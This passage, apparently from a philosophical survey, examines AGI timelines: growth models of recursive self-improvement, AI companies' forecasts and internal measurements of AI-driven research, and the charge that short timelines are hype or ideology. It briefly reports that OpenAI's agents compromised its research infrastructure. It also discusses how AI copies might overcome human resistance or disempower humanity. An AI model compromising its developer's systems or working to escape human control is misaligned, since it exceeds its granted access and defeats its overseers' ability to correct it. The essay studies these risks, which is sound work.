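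This evidence depends on the unit of measurement. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and said in 2024 that nobody had. METR has since published its time horizon measure, which doubles every few months, though Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings don't all represent equal gains in ability. The relevant quantity for the singularity hypothesis is how much AI research an AI can do, which none of the five fields measures.

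### When diminishing returns prevent an explosion

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder. Let A be the capability of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The proportional growth rate g of A is

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because they duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by about 29%.

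Now suppose that AI does the research and that the effort it supplies is proportional to its capability, so R = kA. Substituting this gives

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

If we write the equation as dA/dt = c′ × A^(1+λ−β), where c′ combines the constants, the time taken to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(β−λ). The next doubling starts from 2A, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With β = 0.7, it is 2^0.1, or 1.072, so each doubling takes about 7% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

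| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Long run | Infinite after 14.9 years | Slows down indefinitely |

An explosion is therefore compatible with diminishing returns. In terms of this formula, Bostrom assumed λ = 1 and β = 0 when he interpreted Moore's law. Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find refutes that interpretation by showing that β is above zero. But β has to be at least as large as λ to prevent an explosion.

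Thorstad's own example of chips illustrates the difference. Transistor numbers doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research effort rose roughly eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, R^λ must have risen in step with A^β, so λ/β was about 5. If research effort had automatically doubled every time the number of transistors did, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find.

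Research effort did not do that, of course, because chips can't design chips by themselves. AI research effort may not rise in proportion to AI capability either. If R grows only as A^γ, the condition for acceleration becomes

γ × λ > β

With λ/β at 5, γ would have to be above 0.2, so each doubling of A would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware amounts to saying that γ is small. His case needs both this claim and the evidence on research productivity, and the claim has weaker support.

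### The weak form of the hypothesis

Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer the critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) by distinguishing two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form predicts a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong form adds the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. They argue that the weak form is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one, has better arguments in its favour and is less exposed to the objections.

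The table makes the first of these claims believable. A thousandfold gain takes 7.5 years when growth accelerates and 13.9 years when it slows. If the first doubling took four months instead of a year, the figures would be 2.5 and 4.6 years. People trying to keep control of such systems would have little time in either case. They would also have little time under Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, since capping the speedup of research at tenfold rules out infinite growth but would still let researchers do ten years' work in one.

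But slowing growth is not always fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1.6, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about a thousand years. The weak form therefore also needs evidence that β is not much larger than λ.

Davidson and Kirk-Giannini defend the strong form with a model much like the one above. They take γ to be about 1 by default, meaning that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). For λ/β, they draw on work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on research returns in several areas of software. They give a ratio of 1.51 for linear programming, a method of finding the best solution under a set of constraints, although a more elaborate calculation by Erdil and colleagues gives about 1.08. Another of the figures has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. Since acceleration requires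 a ratio above 1 when γ is 1, these figures show that strong growth is possible, but not that it is likely.

Critics have also questioned whether γ is near 1. One objected that copies of an AI share the same training and blind spots, so running two is not like hiring two researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary engineer, Ava. A laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could learn a different speciality. The critic conceded that a few copies would help but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink. His worry seems to be mainly about λ, since it concerns how much extra researchers add. If copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, estimates of λ from human researchers will be too high for AI.

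Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes the related argument that developers get more repetition and waste as they set more AI agents to work on a problem. It therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect, but still expects changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years.

Thorstad does not accept the weak form as a defence of the hypothesis. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he called it "an entirely different claim" that people use to retreat from what they originally said. He said that until recently everyone had agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth and intelligence far beyond the human level. He did not name Davidson and Kirk-Giannini, and he acknowledged that some researchers had built models to defend the original hypothesis.

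He is right that defending the weak form does not refute his conclusion about the strong form. But someone who wants to know when AI could disempower humanity need not care which form deserves the name "singularity hypothesis". The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* sensibly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but treats a rapid change in abilities that matter for safety as a credible possibility.

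### How strong the feedback is now

The exponents for AI research are now partly measurable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. The condition is the same as before, except that they divide γ into two steps:

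(λ/β) × (research effort gained per point of ability) × (points gained as algorithms improve) > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. They put λ/β at 1, because both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of A, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The condition then holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

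For the actual gain per point, they had only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. A year or so later, engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added

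(ln 4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

The loop is therefore about 56% as strong as it would need to be to keep up the same pace of progress. When algorithms become three times as efficient, the resulting AI raises research effort by a factor of about 1.9, but it would need to raise it by a factor of three.

Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because engineers' time is only one input to research. But the gain per point may have increased recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the recent gain per point would have reached the threshold.

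The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates of that rate. The table repeats their calculation for each estimate, assuming that research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied λ/β | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
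| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which would already have begun. Two of the researchers behind the paper describe the calibration as "very loose" in a research note (METR 2026) and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper supports the conclusion that the loop is probably too weak now, but it doesn't support a confident forecast of when that will change.

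Even if the condition were met, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could improve one part of the research process until another part limited overall progress, a version of Thorstad's bottleneck. They also cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped mostly in large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until developers had more compute. A software-only explosion would then face the same limits on chips and electricity as scaling.

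They think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, affecting work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. This fits METR's recent results, in which models sped up the training of a small language model but could not design a useful test. Narrow acceleration might make AI extraordinarily good at hacking without giving it the judgement it would need to overcome human resistance.

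Progress may not slow down soon even if the loop falls short of the threshold. The threshold condition assumes that developers stop adding researchers and computing power, but they are still adding both. AI companies also earn money from better models and can spend it on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a later version of their model, where it makes acceleration easier to achieve, but they have not yet estimated its strength. In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

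### Which arguments need an explosion

Dung's premise 1 does not need an intelligence explosion. His case for AGI by 2100 rests on scaling, and self-improvement is only one of several advantages he expects AI to have. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over six years. Even at a tenth of that rate on a logarithmic scale, it would do so in 63 years. The feedback loop could strongly affect whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2045, but it matters much less to a premise that allows until 2100.

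Carlsmith's first premise does not require an intelligence explosion either, and Thorstad lists Carlsmith among those who have tried to argue for existential risk without one. The power-seeking argument that Bales and colleagues review concerns how advanced AI systems would pursue their goals, not how quickly they became advanced.

Bostrom's argument, which Yudkowsky shares, depends most on the singularity hypothesis. In Thorstad's reconstruction, superintelligence emerges so quickly that one project gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its AI becomes the only power that matters. Slower growth would give rival developers time to catch up and governments time to respond. Chalmers also relies on the hypothesis to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, but he allows decades for each step, so his argument allows for much slower growth than Bostrom expects.

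Some short timelines depend on the weak form. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 partly because she lowered her threshold to an AI that could automate AI research. If β is much larger than λ, that AI could arrive long before a transformative one, and her original date would be the better estimate for transformative AI. Forecasts of superintelligence within two or three years of AGI also depend on rapid growth, unless they start from an AGI that is already close to superintelligence.

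Thorstad's case bears on Dung's premise 1 in another way, because the premise requires that the AI's attempt would succeed. Thorstad says that without an intelligence explosion, authors can't assume that AI will have vastly superhuman powers, and must explain how more ordinary abilities would be enough. He thinks Carlsmith's list, which includes hacking, money and social influence, leaves most of this unexplained. He notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not cause an existential catastrophe.

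The comparison with nuclear weapons applies better to extinction than to disempowerment, since an AI could leave most people alive and still control what happens to them. Dung can also argue that hundreds of thousands of copies could work together, and none would need to be vastly more intelligent than a person. But the number of copies doesn't show that they would win against people who had years to prepare, and slower growth makes such preparation more likely. Someone who accepts Thorstad's conclusion can therefore think AGI by 2100 is highly probable and still assign premise 1 a noticeably lower probability.

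## What AI companies forecast and report

Much of the evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that do the research. For example, Cunningham and colleagues gauged the feedback loop using a fourfold productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's engineers. Philosophers can draw on a company's aims, its dated predictions, or its measurements of its own work. These support different conclusions, though a single blog post may contain all three.

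### Stated aims

Bales and colleagues write that some leading companies explicitly aim to build general-purpose human-level AI, and they quote two. DeepMind said its long-term aim was to "solve intelligence" by developing AGI. OpenAI wrote that it believed its research "will eventually lead to artificial general intelligence". OpenAI's statement is a prediction rather than an aim, but it gives no date, so no outcome could refute it. Bales and colleagues treat the quotations as signs of optimism among technical experts, and assume for the next step of their argument that the companies succeed.

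A company's aim to build AGI is weak evidence that AGI is feasible, because people also pursue things that turn out to be impossible. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is feasible by 2100, and that rich companies would be pursuing it with 90% probability if it is feasible and 60% if it isn't. Learning that such companies exist should raise her 50% only to 60%. DeepMind's founders already had this aim in 2010, so it can't be a response to progress since then. Companies' spending is better evidence, because a mistake costs them more, but they could earn the money back from systems that fall well short of AGI.

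Companies' aims more directly support Dung's second premise, that someone will build the AI if people can. His first premise already assumes that companies and states put in enough effort, so it doesn't depend on whether they want to.

### Targets and predictions

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI does not say how likely it is to meet the target, and a company may set a target that it has only a modest chance of meeting.

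Meeting the target also depends on what OpenAI chooses to do. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training while it tightened security. It says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make its systems safe enough. So if OpenAI has no automated researcher by the end of March 2028, the reason could be a pause, which would count against Dung's second premise but not the first.

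An automated AI researcher roughly matches the threshold Cotra adopted in 2022, which was an AI that could automate AI research. It would count as PAI in Dung's sense only if it were better at research than people are.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) forecasts that if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI could do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. A time horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, doubling every four months, would reach about 68 hours by December 2026 and 540 hours by December 2027, which is more than thirteen working weeks. Because the forecast extends a published trend, it adds little to what METR's chart already supports. Anthropic gives no date for full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says this is "not inevitable" but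 could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It also considers that progress might stall, perhaps because more compute and data can't produce good research judgement, but thinks a stall is unlikely.

Anthropic had earlier been more definite, telling the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined powerful AI partly as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Such a system would be very close to AGI, so this prediction bears on the timing premise far more directly than a prediction about task lengths.

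Google DeepMind's researchers are more cautious. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) adopt what they call the uncertain timelines assumption. They find it plausible that by 2030 developers will build AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but they put no probability on this. Plausibility is enough for choosing which safety methods to work on, because a method that takes twenty years to develop would be useless if such AI came in five.

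Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely mostly on evidence from outside the company. They cite Cotra's model, Davidson's work, the AI Impacts surveys and a Metaculus question on a demanding Turing test, where the forecast probability of a machine passing by 2029 rose from 26% in 2020 to 80% in 2024. They also cite Armstrong and Sotala's study of failed predictions, and call the record of AI forecasters underwhelming. A philosopher who cites both these sources and Google DeepMind as support is therefore counting much of the same evidence twice.

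### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of its research AI performs. The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

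The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster progress is. If AI did 26% of a fixed workload instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would be finished about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest. It could also be smaller, because Claude's share includes jobs that, according to Anthropic, nobody would otherwise have done. Those jobs raise the share without freeing anybody's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

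The other figures have similar problems.

| Company | What it measured | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 | Company records |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
| Anthropic | Output with AI compared with output without it | About 4 times (median answer, March 2026) | Estimates by 130 research staff |
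| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, about 26% six months earlier | Claude's judgement |
| OpenAI | Agent working time per human workday | 3.1 workdays in August 2026 | Usage records |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half | An AI classifier's judgement |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full day's work. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but it had much more compute than before, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers.

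Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, which models had lacked in METR's tests. It picked 129 moments from real work at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that newer models are improving at this. They don't show that a model would make better decisions than a researcher over a whole project, because in real research nobody picks out in advance the moments when the researcher is about to go wrong.

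In a separate experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

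### What outsiders could check

Readers can inspect OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions but not the records behind their numbers. METR, an outside organization, has seen more of Anthropic's evidence in two reviews.

The first concerned a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. It recommended larger staff surveys with different framing and more detailed answer options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research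 became fully automated.

METR found such an acceleration within months. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a twofold speedup over the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let the reviewers interview its researchers and see benchmark scores for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the confidence interval for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

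Suppose a milestone would have taken ten years at the earlier pace, until late 2036. If the faster pace lasted, developers would reach it in about 2031 on the central estimate, but anywhere from early 2030 to mid-2034 across that interval. Nobody knows whether the pace will last. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

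The redactions went much further than that. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is fair, especially for anyone worried about the speed of AI development, but the redactions leave readers with METR's judgement and little of the evidence behind it.

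The assessment is still better evidence than a company's claim about itself, partly because the result surprised people who had expected less. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card (a technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report a large speedup, but the outsiders' central estimate was higher than the company's minimum.

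### Forecasts that have come due

OpenAI appears to have met its forecast for an AI research intern, though the company judged the result itself. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had reached that level. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system could qualify while often failing at such tasks or needing help with them. Still, the forecast gave a specific date, and the systems had become much more useful by then.

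Anthropic's forecast that AI would be able to do day-long tasks in 2026 was also right by METR's measure, since METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week in its November update. But when Anthropic made the forecast, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, or two working days.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later Claude wrote just over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and Anthropic probably relies on AI more than most companies. Anthropic notes that its leaders have claimed 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. Amodei's prediction was too early, but predicting that the share would stay in the low single digits would have been much further off.

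Elon Musk, who founded xAI, made a worse prediction in March 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. At the end of 2025, the leading models still failed most of METR's software tasks that took people longer than several hours. "Smarter" is vague enough to leave some room for argument, but the prediction still looks wrong.

These cases are too few to show how reliable companies are in general. The two successful forecasts were about the near future, and OpenAI could direct its own staff to work towards the result it had forecast. Neither advantage applies to a forecast of AGI decades ahead.

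### What the companies know that others don't

AI companies' main informational advantage is knowing how their unreleased models perform. Including these models can change estimates of recent progress. thezvi says that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made that argument hard to maintain. Companies also know which experiments failed, how much compute they plan to use and which methods produced the latest gains. Their public aims and targets reveal very little of this, and the internal measurements cover only part of it.

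More disclosure would help, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. But METR reports that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. If people with full access can't tell whether research is going 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, they probably don't have private information that settles when AGI will arrive.

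Inside knowledge helps most in forecasting dates that are close. If a company's researchers already knew in November 2026 everything the public would learn over the next year, that lead would cover most of the time left until OpenAI's target of March 2028, but about 2% of the time until Carlsmith's 2070 and little more than 1% of the time until Dung's 2100. Outsiders would then have good reason to give extra weight to the researchers' forecast for March 2028.

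## The charge that short timelines are hype or ideology

Company researchers' forecasts deserve extra weight only if the researchers say what they believe and have good grounds for it. Critics doubt both, arguing that companies predict imminent AGI because doing so brings in money, or that belief in it comes from an ideology. They also argue that such predictions distract people from present harms, or help bring about the investment they predict. These complaints often appear together, but each may challenge the truth of the timing premise, the evidence for it, or the effects of asserting it.

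### What companies gain

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse technology companies of selling AI through hype in *The AI Con* (2025). They have many kinds of hype in mind, including suggestions that chatbots are conscious. Applied to timelines, their argument runs:

1. AI companies gain investment and influence when people believe that AGI is near.
2. A company that gains from a belief will encourage it whether or not it is true.
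3. So a company's announcement that AGI is near is little evidence that it is.

In support of the first premise, Bender and Hanna report that investors put $41.5 billion of venture capital into generative AI firms in 2023 (*'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their book). This doesn't show how much came from investors who expected AGI, since a company can also earn money from a useful chatbot. But AGI would be worth far more than a chatbot, so the premise is plausible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI, likewise say that powerful companies talk up AGI to raise their value.

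The argument is about evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much evidence an interested company's word provides. Let T be the claim that AGI will arrive soon, and A the event that a company announces it. Then

P(T given A) = P(A given T) × P(T) / [P(A given T) × P(T) + P(A given not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose a reader gives T a probability of 30%. She thinks the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if T is true, and with probability 0.8 if it is false, because it wants the investment either way. After hearing the announcement, her probability should be

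(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

The table keeps the 0.9 and changes only how likely the company is to make the announcement if T is false.

| Chance of the announcement if T is false | Reader's probability after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

In the last row, the announcement is worthless as evidence, so the reader stays at the 30% she started with. Her estimate should fall below that only if companies were more likely to announce short timelines when they were false, perhaps because a company with little to show has to promise more. Normally, a conflict of interest cancels the support that testimony would have given and doesn't affect the other evidence.

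An announcement that goes against the company's interest is stronger evidence. If the company in the example made no announcement, the reader's probability should fall to 0.03 / 0.17, or about 18%. That change is four or five times as large as the one the announcement caused.

Announcements from several companies with a financial interest are better evidence than an announcement from one, but only if they are independent. Five independent announcements of this kind would raise the reader's probability from 30% to 44%. In practice, the companies rely on much of the same evidence and all need investors, so the figure would be nearer to 33%.

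The conflict of interest matters most for predictions that rely heavily on a company's own claims, such as Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and much less for the premise that advanced AI will arrive by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records and not for any connection with AI companies, also think AGI is likely by 2100. The academics who answer the AI Impacts surveys are less clearly disinterested, because excitement about AI also brings money to university departments.

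### Warnings from inside the industry

Some people in the AI industry have asked for development to slow down, which people who only wanted investment would hardly do. In 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, though it didn't call for a slowdown. OpenAI has since paused some of its training over safety.

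Current and former staff have also spoken out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise it freely. It also mentions whistleblowers at OpenAI, who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company was using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks.

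Critics answer that a warning can be good publicity, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. Bender and Hanna describe those who promote AI and those who fear it as two sides of the same coin, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, they say that people concerned about humanity's future should be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but that instead there is a rush to build larger models, which use more energy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI, praise its potential and then warn about its dangers. Musk is an example, since he founded xAI in the same year he signed the letter.

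A warning is stronger evidence of a leader's beliefs when he has more to lose by giving it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader believes AGI is near. Suppose also that a leader who believes this would call for a slowdown with probability 0.3, and one who doesn't would do so with probability 0.1. The call should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 75%. If the publicity is useful enough to make the second probability 0.25, the estimate should rise only to about 55%. A company loses little by calling for everyone to pause, and one that is behind might even benefit. It would lose more by pausing alone, and a person loses more by giving up a well-paid job.

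The critics are therefore right to discount company leaders' public appeals, but their explanation fits employees less well. If fear were simply good marketing, OpenAI would have had little reason to restrict what employees could say. However, it might have welcomed talk of a distant superintelligence while suppressing complaints about its own products.

However, people who sincerely warn about danger can still be wrong, and their warnings often give no date. OpenAI's pause is evidence that its present systems are hard to control, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

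### The ideology argument

Some people may sincerely believe that AGI is near, but for bad reasons. Bender and Hanna allow for this when they call some of the billionaires who fund AI "true believers". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to enhanced or artificial minds that surpass humanity and spread through space. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

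Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that much of the motivation for building AGI goes back to twentieth-century British and American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They say the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they add that nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI for safety.

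Gebru and Torres are explaining why people want to build AGI, which is a different question from when it will arrive. To use their work against the timing premise, a critic has to argue further:

1. Many of the people who forecast AGI within decades belong to these movements or get their money from them.
2. The movements give their members reasons to expect AGI soon that have nothing to do with evidence, such as the hope of a technological paradise.
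3. So these people's forecasts are weak evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

The first premise is true of some of the evidence philosophers use. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which produced all the investigations behind his 65%. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes Open Philanthropy as a large effective altruist funder. Torres links Bostrom to all seven movements in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with Gebru. The premise doesn't apply to the AI Impacts surveys in the same way, because the surveyors took respondents' names from conference papers.

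The usual reply is that a belief's origin doesn't refute it, and that to think otherwise is the genetic fallacy. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy and compares the argument to calling someone a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one. The reply works against anyone who concludes that AGI is not coming, but not against step 3, which is only about evidence. If someone chose a date for AGI by rolling dice, the date might be right, but nobody else would have any reason to believe it.

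Where a forecast comes from matters less when the forecaster shows her reasoning. Anyone can check Cotra's multiplication of the brain's computation per second by the number of seconds in 32 years. But she weighted her hypotheses partly by intuition, so a shared outlook could affect the result unnoticed. Still, the simplest version of Davidson's formula gave a far lower probability of advanced AI by 2070 than Cotra's model did, although both came from Open Philanthropy. An ideology that dictated the answer would not have produced such different estimates.

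The second premise also needs evidence about cause and effect. People might expect AGI soon because they joined one of these movements, or might have joined because they already expected it. Brennan supports the second explanation, arguing that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within thirty years. Brennan adds that many effective altruists who worry about AI reject transhumanism, so holding one of the seven views doesn't mean holding the rest. Both explanations could be true, since a group that attracts believers can also make them more confident by surrounding them with people who agree.

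Bender and Hanna also make an argument from history that would affect what the timing premise means. They say that general intelligence can't be measured, and that people developed the idea to rank races and justify inequality. Microsoft researchers who claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI took their definition of intelligence from a newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between races mostly to genes. The researchers removed the definition when Bender and Hanna told them where it came from.

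If "general intelligence" means nothing, a forecast of AGI can't be true or false. But Dung's premise 1 requires only PAI, which, like HLMI in the surveys, doesn't depend on any measure of general intelligence. A machine that could break into any computer network would be dangerous even if no one could give it an intelligence score. The objection is stronger against claims that superintelligence will exceed human intelligence by some multiple, because those claims require a single scale of intelligence.

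### Speculation in academic papers

Bareis (University of Fribourg) and Ackerl and Heil (both Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) examined whether peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI supports its claims. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, analysed 81 articles. At least two of the three reviewers read each article.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that much of this literature is speculative. Many authors treat AI as a rival to humans and judge its progress by games and tests. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or sentient, often without explaining how. AGI remains poorly defined, and some papers treat its arrival as almost certain. Hardly any papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that AI depends on. Thorstad's work on growth is one exception.

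They also object to the dates and probabilities themselves. Their examples include the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which several of the papers cite, and Dung's date of 2100. They say such numbers make an author look like an expert who can calculate the future and encourage readers to think they must act.

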